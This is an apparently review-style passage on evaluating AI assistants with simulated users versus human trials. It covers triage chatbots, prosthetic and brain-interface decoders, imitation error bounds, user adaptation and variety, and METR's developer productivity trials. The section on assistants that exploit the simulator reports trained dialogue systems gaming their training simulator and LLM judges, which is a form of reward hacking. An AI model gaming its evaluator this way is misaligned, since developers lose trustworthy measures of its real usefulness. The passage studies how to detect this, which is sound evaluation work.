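The score of a model working alone also depends on the test. ChatGPT Health did poorly in a static test by Ramaswamy and colleagues of triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. In more than half of the emergencies, it advised seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. Its advice got worse when the description mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this detail raised the odds of a different recommendation by a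 factor of about 12, mostly toward less urgent care, though the size of the effect is very uncertain (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6).

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reused 60 written cases from an earlier triage study. In one version of the test, a language model rewrote each case as a patient might put it, ending with a question such as whether they needed to be seen and how soon. The rewriting could change the style but not add or remove facts, yet the format of the test still affected how often models failed. This separates the wording of a message from its content, but it doesn't test what happens when patients fail to mention something important, which may be the mistake that matters most with real patients.

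*Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) tested whether an assistant does better with people when it asks for missing information. Adults with a health question of their own used an ordinary chatbot and one that asked clarifying questions, in random order, for at least three minutes each. The paper reports benefits from seeking context. Because participants brought their own questions, they had no assigned role to misremember, but nobody knew the right answers. The study therefore compared satisfaction and preference, and can't show whether the clarifying questions led to more accurate conclusions.

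*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) made a similar comparison among 5,960 US adults through a health app. To prepare for a doctor's appointment, participants used either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two versions of an agent that led them through a series of steps. Clinicians who reviewed the conversations rated the agents' help as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient, and about as safe as the chatbot's. People who used the agents also felt better prepared and more confident about what to ask.

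Preparing for an appointment is a more modest aim than diagnosis, because a doctor will still examine the patient. Like the study with clarifying questions, this trial shows that real people can benefit from a change in how an assistant talks to them. Because all three groups used a chatbot, it does not show how they would have done without one.

### Decoding signals from muscles

Many artificial hands respond to electrical signals from the muscles in the user's forearm. Electrodes on the skin pick up the signals, and a program called a classifier predicts which movement the person intends, such as closing the hand or turning the wrist. Researchers often test classifiers offline, on recorded signals. When people use the hand, they see what it does and adjust, which makes a closed loop.

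In *Real-Time and Offline Evaluation of Myoelectric Pattern Recognition*, Abbaspour, Naber and colleagues (2021) compared nine classifiers offline and in real time. Fifteen people without disabilities first recorded ten hand and wrist movements, holding each movement three times for three seconds. The researchers used part of each recording for training and another part for the offline test. The same people then made the movements live, and each classifier had ten seconds to reach 20 correct decisions. The table gives the percentage accuracy of six of the classifiers.

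| Classifier | Offline | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 97.9 | 69.3 |
| Maximum likelihood | 97.0 | 68.4 |
| Decision tree | 92.2 | 59.8 |
| Multilayer perceptron (a small neural network) | 91.7 | 69.8 |
| Support vector machine | 84.8 | 43.0 |
| Regulatory feedback network | 81.0 | 60.9 |

The best live result was 28 points below the best offline one, although the paper's conclusion gives the difference as about 14%. Even the live figures overstate performance, because they leave out movements that the classifier failed to complete in time. More than a quarter of movements were left out for this reason, even for the classifiers with the best completion rates.

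Several features made the offline test easier than the live one. It used only the middle 70% of each contraction, when the signal is steadiest, while the live test included the start of the movement. It also cut the recordings into overlapping 200-millisecond pieces, one starting every 50 milliseconds, and divided them at random between training and testing. Many test pieces therefore shared most of their signal with a piece used for training.

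The classifiers' ranking carried over from offline to live testing much better than their level of performance did. Across all nine classifiers, the offline and live rankings have a correlation of about 0.8, and the two worst offline were also the two worst live. But the regulatory feedback network, which was slightly behind the support vector machine offline, was 18 points ahead of it live, a significant difference. The neural network also overtook the decision tree. Both are true reversals of a static test's results, but in each case the offline difference was too small to be significant. A developer who used the offline test only to discard the weakest classifiers would have made no serious mistake.

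*Offline Accuracy* (Ortiz Catalan, Rouhani and colleagues, 2015) looked for a better offline measure. The paper points out that the usual overall accuracy counts correct rejections as well as correct detections. With ten possible movements, each attempt involves ten yes-or-no decisions. A classifier that picks the wrong movement gets two of these wrong, because it misses the right movement and accepts a wrong one, but it correctly rejects the other eight. A classifier that is right only half the time therefore scores 90%. Measures that concentrate on detections and false alarms describe the classifier better, but none of the offline measures in the study predicted how well a classifier decoded movements in real time.

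### From the laboratory to an artificial hand

Offline accuracy is also a poor guide to which patients will do well. In *Translating Research on Myoelectric Control into Clinics*, Vujaklija, Roche and colleagues (2017) gave seven men who had lost a hand the same type of artificial hand. In one clinical test, patients move as many wooden blocks as they can over a barrier, usually in one minute. On the three hand movements this test mainly requires, the classifier was 89% accurate for one patient, who moved 5 blocks, and 79% accurate for another, who moved 12. In a longer test of everyday tasks, scored from 0 to 100, two patients with accuracies between 70% and 75% scored 27 and 47.

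These offline tests were more realistic than most, because the patients wore the hand and the test signals came from arm positions that the classifier hadn't trained on. In conventional tests, without the hand and in a single arm position, accuracy averaged over 90%. Yet most of the patients couldn't then complete the clinical tests until the classifier was retrained on new recordings. A high offline score can therefore come before a complete failure to do the task, but with only seven patients and one control method, the study can't show whether choosing by offline accuracy would have led to the wrong method.

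Offline tests can also be too pessimistic about how well people will do in live use. Hwang and colleagues (2017) had 14 people, one of them born with a limb deficiency, steer toward targets using muscle signals. Changing the position of the arm significantly reduced offline accuracy but didn't significantly affect live control, because participants could see their errors and correct them.

### Moving a cursor with brain signals

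Users make the same kind of correction with brain–computer interfaces, in which a program called a decoder translates the activity of neurons into the movement of a cursor or robotic arm. *Bias, optimal linear estimation* (Chase, Schwartz and Kass, 2009) compared decoders on recorded activity and in closed-loop control, and found a smaller gap between them in closed-loop control. If a decoder always pulls the cursor a little to the left, a test on recorded activity counts the error at every step, but a user can learn to aim a little to the right. Such corrections shrink the better decoder's advantage, even if the ranking stays the same.

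A simulated user who reacts to the cursor can account for some of this. In *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model*, researchers built such a model for each of three participants in a clinical trial of implanted electrodes. Using data that had not gone into building it, they showed that the model could predict how a participant's performance would change when the cursor moved faster or more smoothly, and when the targets changed in size or distance.

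They then used the model to design a new rule for the cursor's speed. Two of the participants tried it and reached targets faster than with a standard decoder that the researchers had already optimized. The simulated user worked because it was based on measurements of the particular person and included that person's corrections. Like Levine and Koester's more accurate simulated typist, it could be built only after a trial with the people it represented.

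## Why simulated people and real people give different answers

A simulated person can match a real person's choices almost perfectly and still produce a badly wrong score. Suppose each works with the same assistant for $T$ steps and earns between 0 and 1 point at each step. Suppose also that in every situation their action probabilities differ by at most $\delta$ in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions. If $\delta=0.01$, the simulated person's probability of taking any given action is within one percentage point of the real person's.

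*Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) traces how such errors spread, from actions to situations to total reward. A different action can lead to a different situation, so by the start of step $t$ the probabilities of the possible situations can differ by $(t-1)\delta$. The choice made at step $t$ adds another $\delta$. The expected reward at that step can therefore differ by at most $t\delta$, and summing over all the steps gives

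$$|J(\hat H,R)-J(H,R)|\;\le\;\delta\,(1+2+\dots+T)=\delta\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

With $\delta=0.01$ and $T=400$, the length of an Overcooked test game in the 2019 study, the bound is 802. The highest possible return is 400, so the bound guarantees nothing.

A more careful count lowers the bound to 303. It can't be lowered further, because the clone with a 1% chance per step of getting permanently stuck reaches it exactly. If normal play earns a point per step, the person earns 400 points and the clone earns 97 on average, a difference of 303.

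Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that errors do less damage when the effect of each one is limited. If one odd action can change the final score by at most $u$ points when the real person plays on afterward, the total error is at most $uT\delta$. If $u$ is 5, that is 20 points out of 400. The same 1% inaccuracy is therefore minor in a task where the person can recover from an odd action, but ruinous in one like Hanabi, where a few wrong plays wipe out the score. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) also derives an error that grows with the square of the task's length, and warns against relying on one-step accuracy in long tasks.

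### Errors that cancel

A wrong score doesn't have to mean a wrong ranking. If $e(R)$ is again the simulator's error for assistant $R$, then

$$J(\hat H,A)-J(\hat H,B)=\big[J(H,A)-J(H,B)\big]+\big[e(A)-e(B)\big]$$

If a simulator adds 20 points to every assistant's score, then $e(A)=e(B)$, so the errors cancel and the measured gap between the assistants is correct. For example, an unnaturally polite simulated customer may still give an accurate comparison if the politeness makes every assistant's job easier by the same amount.

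The simulator ranks two assistants in the wrong order when its errors favor the worse one by more than the real gap between them. Testers seldom know whether the simulator scores an assistant too high or too low, so they can trust the order only if the simulated gap is larger than $|e(A)|+|e(B)|$. If the simulator is within 4 points for A and 5 for B, a lead of 10 points is safe and a lead of 8 is not. The theoretical bound is useless for this check because it allows errors of up to 303 points for each assistant, which would require a lead of more than 606 points in a 400-point game. Testers have to estimate the errors from trials with people and look for causes that affect one assistant more than another.

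### Situations that the assistant creates

The bound assumes the model is accurate in every situation, but a developer can check it only in recorded ones. A new assistant may put people in situations that the recordings don't contain. These situations differ between assistants, so the resulting errors don't cancel when the assistants are compared.

A developer can detect this by recording people working with the new assistant and checking whether the model predicts their actions as well as it predicted those of the original players. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate people moving toward goals on a grid. The model predicted 79% of actions in games kept out of training, but 73% when new participants played with five new AI partners. Unfamiliar situations may not explain the whole drop, because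 the researchers told the original players which goal to reach and let the later ones choose.

Ross and colleagues offer a remedy called DAgger. The model acts, an expert supplies the action they would have taken in each situation the model reached, and the developer adds these actions to the training data and retrains the model. Carroll and colleagues suggest a version for simulated people, in which developers periodically record people working with the current assistant and retrain the human model. This requires new human data whenever the assistant changes substantially.

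### People who learn and adapt

Most simulated people act the same way in their hundredth game as in their first. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues isolated the effect of ignoring adaptation by changing only the simulated person. In their game, a person and an AI each walk to one of two goals, and they score only if both reach goals of the same type, such as a star. They can't communicate, but they can see each other move. Behavior-AI had trained with the clone, a simulated person that ignored the AI's movements. Belief-AI had trained with the watcher, which used those movements to infer the AI's goal. The table gives the average team scores over 10,000 simulated games.

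| Simulated person | Self-play | Co-play | MEP | Behavior-AI | Belief-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play partner | 0.625 | 0.614 | 0.613 | 0.525 | 0.618 |
| Clone | 0.490 | 0.578 | 0.593 | 0.633 | 0.576 |
| Watcher | 0.641 | 0.626 | 0.648 | 0.657 | 0.768 |

In each row, the AI that trained with that partner did best, so simulation alone couldn't show which AI was best overall. The researchers then recruited 400 people and gave each of them one of the five AIs. Belief-AI did significantly better than the other four. It had come fourth in tests with the clone, even though the clone predicted nearly three quarters of these people's actions.

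The simulated watcher picked the right winner, but it is probably better than people at inferring an AI's goal from its movements. When people watched AIs that weren't trained to make their goals obvious, they identified the goal only 55% to 60% of the time, slightly better than guessing.

Replaying old inputs on a new system is another way to measure adaptation. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for an image generator, with at least ten attempts each. People using DALL-E 3 matched the picture more closely than people using the older DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, they got 51% of this improvement. The other 49% came from people writing different prompts for the better model. A simulated user that replayed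 recorded prompts would have missed about half of the improvement.

A rigid assistant can also benefit when people adapt to it. In an Overcooked trial described in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), one agent followed a fixed route, and people easily adapted by going the other way. The paper suggests that this may have improved people's ratings of the agent.

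As people adapt to shared control, the meaning of their commands can change. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024) found that when a robot shows its estimate of what the person wants, people intervene more if it is wrong and let go of the controls if it is right, so an untouched joystick becomes a sign of agreement. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) lists a similar change as a limitation of its method, since users may stop steering once they trust the robot to recognize the task. The simulated pilots in the flight studies did not reproduce this growing trust in the copilot.

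The simplest check for learning is to plot people's results by session. In *One Body, Two Minds*, the average time to complete the tasks with the robotic hand fell from 306 seconds in the first trial to 251 in the second and 235 in the third. The last drop was not statistically significant, so most of the learning was over quickly. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) reports that people's Overcooked scores rose during the evaluation, in which about half the participants described themselves as novices. If people take longer to learn one assistant than another, the assistants' ranking after one session may differ from their ranking after ten. Few studies would reveal this. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, found only seven works in which the person and the AI both adapted, and almost none that measured whether this improved their joint results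 over time.

### Effort and attention outside the score

The time people spend reading word predictions can cancel out the keystrokes they save. Jahani and colleagues describe a more general version of this trade-off. Someone who puts in effort $x$ gets a result of quality $Q$ and has to subtract the cost of the effort:

$$Q=1-e^{-\theta s x},\qquad U=Q-kx$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's capability, $s$ the user's skill and $k$ the penalty the user places on a unit of effort. The user does best to stop when $Q=1-k/(\theta s)$. With $k=0.1$ and $s=1$, a user stops at a quality of 0.5 when $\theta$ is 0.2 and at 0.8 when $\theta$ is 0.5. Simulated users usually have no penalty for effort, so $k$ is zero and they can keep refining until the result is nearly perfect with either system. The difference in quality between the systems then disappears. Limiting the number of turns prevents some of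 this, but only if the limit is close to the point where people give up.

Human trials can reveal hidden effort if they measure more than the score. In *NestRL* (2026), 25 people played Overcooked with several agents. After each round, they filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire covering mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. *SARI* (2022) measured how much effort people put into steering a robot arm that learned from repeated use.

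The division of work can also change while the team's score stays the same. In an Overcooked study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people delivered a growing share of the soups from one game to the next, but the team's score stayed flat. The larger share isn't necessarily a burden, since people may have preferred delivering soups to fetching onions. A workload questionnaire could help show whether they felt burdened.

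### Variety among people

A simulator can represent one kind of user perfectly and still choose the wrong assistant. Suppose assistant A scores 90 with forthcoming users, who volunteer the details it needs, and 40 with terse ones. Assistant B asks more questions and scores 75 with both. If a share $p$ of users is terse, A's average is

$$90(1-p)+40p=90-50p$$

A's average score is above B's 75 only while $p$, the share of terse users, is below 0.3. In a simulation where every user is forthcoming, A wins by 15 points. If 40% of real users are terse, B wins by 75 to 70. Adding terse users to the simulation would correct the result, and any share above 30% would give the right winner. Making the forthcoming users more lifelike wouldn't help, because the simulation already has the right scores for them.

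Yu, Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in Overcooked, where they trained an agent with partners that had random private preferences. They report that cloned cooks cover only a narrow range of human play. Three of their four agents scored between 160 and 164 with these clones in the Coordination Ring kitchen. The clones couldn't play in the kitchen with tomatoes, so the researchers used a scripted partner there that only put tomatoes in the pot. The agent trained with varied preferences scored 278 with this partner, and the other three scored between 16 and 23.

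In the same kitchen, with real people who chose to make onion soup, the new agent scored 340 and the best of the other agents scored 344. Assuming the human and scripted results are comparable, the new agent would have the higher average if slightly more than 1% of players behaved like the tomato script. A rare kind of user can change which assistant scores higher on average if one assistant fails completely with them.

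A developer can test for this by running the simulation separately for each kind of user, calculating the mix of users at which the ranking of the two assistants changes, and estimating the real mix from existing records. This doesn't require a trial of either assistant, but someone has to think of the relevant kinds of user.

People also vary in how willing they are to adapt. The robot in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) keeps to the better way of doing a task if the person seems adaptable, and otherwise follows the person's preference. In a trial with 51 people, this led to better choices than always following the person's preference, while people's trust in the robot stayed high. A simulation in which everyone adapted would have shown no reason for the robot to follow a person's preference.

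### Assistants that exploit the simulator

The causes described so far would exist even if nobody had optimized an assistant against the simulator. Training adds to them because it favors assistants that the simulator scores too high. Choosing the top scorer among finished assistants has the same effect, but milder. If 20 assistants are equally good and the simulator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top score will be about 9 points too high on average.

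*Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) trained dialogue systems with two simulators, one based on a hand-written agenda and one learned from recorded dialogues. Systems trained with the agenda simulator succeeded in 99.5% of dialogues with it, but in only 45.5% with the learned one. Systems trained with the learned simulator succeeded in 96.6% of dialogues with it and 94.0% with the agenda simulator. Their success rate with the agenda simulator had fallen from 97.3% after 1,000 training dialogues to 94.0% after 4,000, and the paper suggests that longer training had taught them to exploit flaws in the learned simulator. *ConvLab-3* (2022) found the same imbalance among three simulators, with a system trained on the agenda simulator performing very well only with that one.

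Developers can check whether an assistant is exploiting its training simulator by saving the assistant at several points during training and testing each version with a simulator it hasn't trained with. If its score rises with the training simulator but falls with the other, it has probably begun to exploit the first one.

Suh and colleagues trained one chat assistant with a role-playing user and another with a fine-tuned user. They also tested both assistants with a third simulator, which was fine-tuned on different conversations and not used in the training. The table gives the scores out of 100, which the researchers compared with the choices of 283 people.

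| Tested with | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Unseen fine-tuned user | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Tests with the role-playing user showed little difference between the two trained assistants. People preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned user 57.3% of the time, and tests with the unseen simulator correctly put it well ahead.

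But the unseen simulator also showed a 12-point gain from role-play training, while people had no preference between the trained assistant and the untrained one. The language models that judged these tests had apparently also supplied the training rewards, so the assistant may have learned to suit the judges as well as the simulated user. When Suh and colleagues used different judges and tasks from real conversations, the assistant trained with role-play beat the untrained one in 55.4% of comparisons, much closer to the 50.6% found with people. An independent test should therefore use a different judge as well as a different simulated user.

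Short tests can also hide the problem. An assistant trained with another role-playing model fell further behind as conversations with the fine-tuned user got longer, but with the role-playing user the gap stayed about the same. Training with a more capable role-playing model didn't significantly improve the resulting assistant. Increasing the size of the fine-tuned user model did help, raising the assistant's win rate over the untrained one from 68% at 7 billion parameters to 75% at 32 billion.

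Gains made in simulation can also carry over to other simulators. *MIMESIS* (2026) compared three agents: one trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, one trained with the paper's own user simulator, and one trained with that simulator and a further training method. The first agent did worst and the third did best with all nine simulated users in the test. If the gains had depended on one simulator's quirks, they would probably have disappeared with some of the others. The nine could still share a flaw, such as too much patience, that favors the same agent every time.

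## How human trials of assistants are designed and what they cost

Only a trial with people can reveal a flaw that all simulated users share. But human trials have their own errors, many of which depend on how researchers assign assistants to participants.

In a between-subject trial, each participant uses one assistant. In a within-subject trial, each participant tries all of them. A simple model of one result is

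$$y=p+a+o+\varepsilon$$

where $p$ is the participant's own skill, $a$ is the effect of the assistant, $o$ is the effect of when in the session the participant used it, and $\varepsilon$ is chance. When the same person uses two assistants, $p$ is the same in both results and disappears from the difference. A between-subject trial has to average it out over many people. The price of a within-subject trial is the order effect, $o$.

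### Balancing the order

Laidlaw and colleagues used a within-subject design for their Minecraft trial. After reading a guide to the controls and doing a practice build, each participant built the same house once alone, once with each of the two assistants, and once with the human expert. Each of the 16 participants had a different house.

By the fifth build, a participant knows the house and the controls much better than at the start. A Latin square prevents this from favoring one condition. It is a table in which every condition appears once in each row and once in each column, as in this example for four participants:

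| | Build 2 | Build 3 | Build 4 | Build 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | Alone | Imitation | Expert | Assistance game |
| Participant 2 | Imitation | Assistance game | Alone | Expert |
| Participant 3 | Assistance game | Expert | Imitation | Alone |
| Participant 4 | Expert | Alone | Assistance game | Imitation |

Suppose practice alone makes each build 10 actions shorter than the one before. If everyone built alone in build 2 and with the assistance-game assistant in build 5, the assistant would appear to save 30 actions even if it did nothing. In the square, practice shortens builds in every condition by the same average of 15 actions relative to build 2, so it doesn't bias the comparison.

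This square also makes each condition follow every other condition exactly once. That matters if, for example, people learn a good strategy from the expert and use it in the next build. A square made by rotating one order doesn't do this, because most conditions always follow the same condition. Laidlaw and colleagues drew four random orders and expanded them into 16, one per participant, apparently by rotation. Using four starting orders reduces the problem but doesn't guarantee perfect balance.

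Even perfectly balancing the order of conditions leaves a comparison biased if one condition harms performance in the next but the reverse doesn't happen. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports such harm after about ten minutes of AI help. In the first experiment, 354 people solved 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. Those who had access to GPT-5 for the first 12 solved 57% of the last three, compared with 73% for the others.

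In a within-subject trial of the same assistant, half the participants would work alone after using the AI. If they were affected in the same way, the average score for working alone would be 65% instead of 73%, and the assistant would look 8 points more useful than it is. In a second experiment with 667 people, Liu, Christian and colleagues added a pretest and gave the control group a matching sidebar. The two groups scored 71% and 77%, which would bias a within-subject trial by 3 points. Researchers can look for this bias by comparing only the first condition each participant tried, although this discards most of the data.

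### Blinding and measurement

In the single-blind Minecraft trial, participants didn't know whether the three helpers differed, but they knew when they were building alone. No design can completely hide the absence of a helper. A placebo copilot like Schaff and Walter's works only if the real assistant's actions are hard to notice, so it wouldn't work for a chat assistant, because participants would notice that the placebo never replied.

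Laidlaw and colleagues asked participants after each build to rate the help and say, for example, whether the assistant had understood their intentions. They also counted each participant's actions and divided them by the number the same person needed when building alone. Someone who needed 250 actions alone and 200 with an assistant would score 0.8. This ratio makes large and small houses comparable, but if a participant's solo build went badly, every assistant looks better for that participant.

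People can report which assistant they liked, but they are poor judges of how much it helped. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers. Their tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to METR (2026). The developers had expected AI to make them faster, as Fortune reported, and afterward they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

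People may also fail to notice an assistant's influence on their decisions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experts analyze data with an AI agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The experts, who didn't know this, followed the agent's preference on 86% of the analytical decisions, against 50% expected by chance. When they justified their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent.

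### What the trials cost

The table shows what four trials paid their participants. The totals are calculated from the rates, assuming for METR that each of its 246 tasks took one or two hours.

| Trial | Participants | Rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and colleagues, Minecraft | 16 | $20 each | $320 |
| Strouse and colleagues, Overcooked | 114 | $10.74 each on average | $1,220 |
| *SimulatorArena*, chat | 107 | $5.33 or $6.50 per conversation | $5,400 |
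| METR, programming | 16 | $150 per hour | $37,000–74,000 |

Human trials differ in cost mostly because they need different kinds of participants. An online volunteer can learn to play Overcooked in a few minutes, but only an experienced developer can do the work that METR wanted to measure.

A trial can cost much more than the payments for its final sessions. The conversations in *SimulatorArena* cost about $10,000, including pilot studies, bonuses and the recruitment platform's commission. (The paper's appendix gives the pay for a tutoring conversation as $7.50 instead of $5.33, which would raise the total in the table to about $6,400.) The first author also checked the conversations after each batch and barred workers who had submitted poor ones, about 6% of the total.

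A simulated conversation with a profile cost $0.09 for tutoring and $0.10 for writing, so replacing all 909 human conversations once would cost about $86. But the study spent around $50,000 on language models in total, five times the cost of the human data, because the researchers had to run many versions of the simulator, with several models, to find which ones agreed with people. Simulation is cheap only after this comparison has been paid for, and only while its results still apply.

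Human trials also take more time. A conversation in *SimulatorArena* lasted over 20 minutes, and the whole collection took more than 300 hours. The Overcooked sessions of Strouse and colleagues averaged 31 minutes, or 59 hours in total. Many participants can play at once online, but with a single robot the same sessions would fill more than seven eight-hour days, not counting setup or repairs. A researcher would also have to be present throughout. The Minecraft trial was similarly limited because every session needed the human expert for one of the builds.

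An ethics committee usually has to approve a trial before it begins. DeepMind's committee judged that the Overcooked study posed minimal risk. A trial of a robot that feeds or washes people would presumably need a more demanding review.

### Problems that a larger budget doesn't solve

Higher pay can persuade eligible people to take part, but it can't increase the number who are eligible. This limit is most serious for assistants meant for people with a particular disability. *SAPS* tested with one intended user, and *Giving Sense to Inputs* tested with three.

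Another difficulty is that paid participants usually pursue somebody else's goal. *SimulatorArena* found that assigning random problems or topics produced shallow conversations, so it let participants pick from 1,000 math problems or a list of writing topics, or propose a topic of their own, such as a grandmother's biscuit recipe. Before writing, participants also answered at least six questions about what they wanted in the document.

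This made the conversations more natural but the comparison less exact, because the nine assistants no longer faced the same tasks. In the Minecraft trial, by contrast, participants built houses they hadn't designed, but the researchers knew exactly which blocks were correct.

Researchers also can't repeat a trial with the same people, because they have learned from the first one. New participants may give different results even with the same assistant and task. In *SimulatorArena*, 34 pairs of participants happened to work on the same math problem with the same tutor. In 35% of these pairs, only one person reached the right answer. Someone who wants to add a tenth assistant later should therefore test at least one of the original nine again with the new group, to see how much the groups differ.

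By then, the original nine models may no longer be of interest. *SimulatorArena* had people talk only to models from 2024 or earlier and tested newer ones, such as GPT-5, only with simulated users.

### When people won't work without the assistant

METR's first trial avoided artificial goals by having developers choose tasks from their own to-do lists. METR then randomized whether they could use AI on each task. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results had become unreliable.

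Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). But more developers were now refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

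Random assignment can't correct for developers choosing which tasks to submit, because they choose before the tasks are assigned. If AI cuts the time needed by 5% on seven tasks out of ten and by 50% on the other three, the average saving is 18.5%. But if the developer submits only the first seven, even a perfectly run experiment will find a saving of 5%.

Problems also arose after the assignment. Developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slowest ones, the finished tasks would make working without AI look faster than it is. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they couldn't say how long the original task had taken.

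METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the real benefit. This depends on the developers being right about which tasks AI helps with, and in 2025 they had been wrong about AI's overall effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, suggests that their expectations are now somewhat informative. It estimated a 6% speed-up across all tasks, but 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The tasks they withheld were probably more like the second group. Reluctance to work without AI isn't the only possible explanation for the missing data, because METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have driven some developers away.

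METR then considered other designs. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would make it harder for developers to withhold individual tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would be less likely to detect an effect. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Questionnaires don't require anyone to give up AI, but they bring back the problem of self-assessment. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers' estimates had been in 2025.

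The most recent attempt, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), appeared on November 30. This pilot randomly assigned every participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them all eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

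This design gives participants no reason to refuse and no opportunity to withhold tasks. But because nobody worked without AI, it measures only how much better one model is than another, not whether either model helps at all. The participants were also, once again, working on someone else's task.

### Human trials as a standard

When simulation and a human trial disagree, the trial is usually the better evidence, but its participants may differ from the people who will use the assistant. *SimulatorArena* accepted only workers in the United States, Great Britain and Australia who had completed at least 1,000 tasks with a 98% approval rate. These workers are practiced at following instructions and probably more patient than an ordinary user. Strouse and colleagues recruited only US residents with a good record on a similar crowdwork platform.

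Novelty can raise or lower a score. One Overcooked participant wrote that they had never laughed so much, but that enthusiasm might fade within a month of daily use. Another said it took a while to work out a strategy with some partners, so those partners' scores in the one-minute games may have been too low. By contrast, the Minecraft participants built the same house repeatedly, so they may have needed less help than someone starting a new one.

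A short session can also end before the assistant's harmful effects appear. In the study by Liu, Christian and colleagues, the AI improved participants' results while they had access to it, but they scored lower and were more likely to give up on the problems that followed. A trial that stopped before those problems would have recorded only the benefit.

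## Sample size and statistical power in human trials

When people try two equally good assistants, one will almost always do slightly better by chance. These chance differences tend to be larger when fewer people take part. Researchers therefore decide how small a real difference they want to detect, and then recruit enough people to distinguish it from chance. Most aim for a statistical power of 80%, meaning the trial would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five.

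### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose each of $n$ participants tries two assistants, and the researchers subtract one score from the other for each person. If the true average difference is $\delta$ and the standard deviation of the differences is $s$, the observed average varies around $\delta$ with a standard error of $s/\sqrt n$.

At the usual 5% level, a result is significant if the observed average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A normally distributed result has an 80% chance of exceeding a point 0.84 standard errors below its mean. The true difference must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors from zero:

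$$\delta=(1.96+0.84)\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\approx\frac{7.85}{d^2},\quad d=\frac{\delta}{s}$$

The effect size $d$ is the difference in units of the standard deviation. For $d=0.5$, the formula gives 32 people.

If each person uses only one assistant, the two averages come from separate groups, so their variances add. Each group then needs $15.7/d^2$ people, where $d$ is now the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation of people's scores.

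| Effect size $d$ | Everyone tries both assistants | Two separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 197 | 393 in each |
| 0.3 | 88 | 175 in each |
| 0.5 | 32 | 63 in each |
| 0.8 | 13 | 25 in each |

These numbers are slightly too low because researchers have to estimate $s$ from the same data. Adding two people to a within-subject trial roughly corrects for this.

In the two columns, $d$ is calculated with different standard deviations, so the same assistant can have a different $d$ in each design. The two values are equal if people's scores with the two assistants have a correlation of 0.5. If people who do well with one assistant nearly always do well with the other, the differences between their two scores vary much less than the scores do. With a correlation of 0.8, a between-subject effect of 0.5 becomes a within-subject effect of 0.79, and 13 people are enough.

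The Minecraft trial had 16 participants. With that many, the smallest effect size that researchers can detect with 80% power is about 0.7. Laidlaw and colleagues used a one-sided test, which tests for a difference in only one direction and lowers the figure to about 0.62. They would probably have missed a benefit half that size.

### People and trials

Someone who plays 20 games with each assistant provides more information than someone who plays one, but doesn't replace 19 other people. Suppose an assistant raises scores by 5 points on average. The benefit varies between people with a standard deviation of 8, and each game adds random noise with a standard deviation of 12. If everyone plays $k$ games in each condition, the number of people needed is

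$$n=7.85\times\frac{8^2+2\times12^2/k}{5^2}$$

The noise counts twice because it affects the games with the assistant and those without it.

| Games per condition | People needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 111 |
| 4 | 43 |
| 20 | 25 |
| Unlimited | 21 |

Having each person play more games reduces only the second part of the numerator. Even if the researchers measured each person's benefit perfectly, they would still need 21 people because the benefit varies from person to person. Whether to add people or games depends on which costs more. The plan with 111 people takes 222 games in total, and the one with 43 people takes 344.

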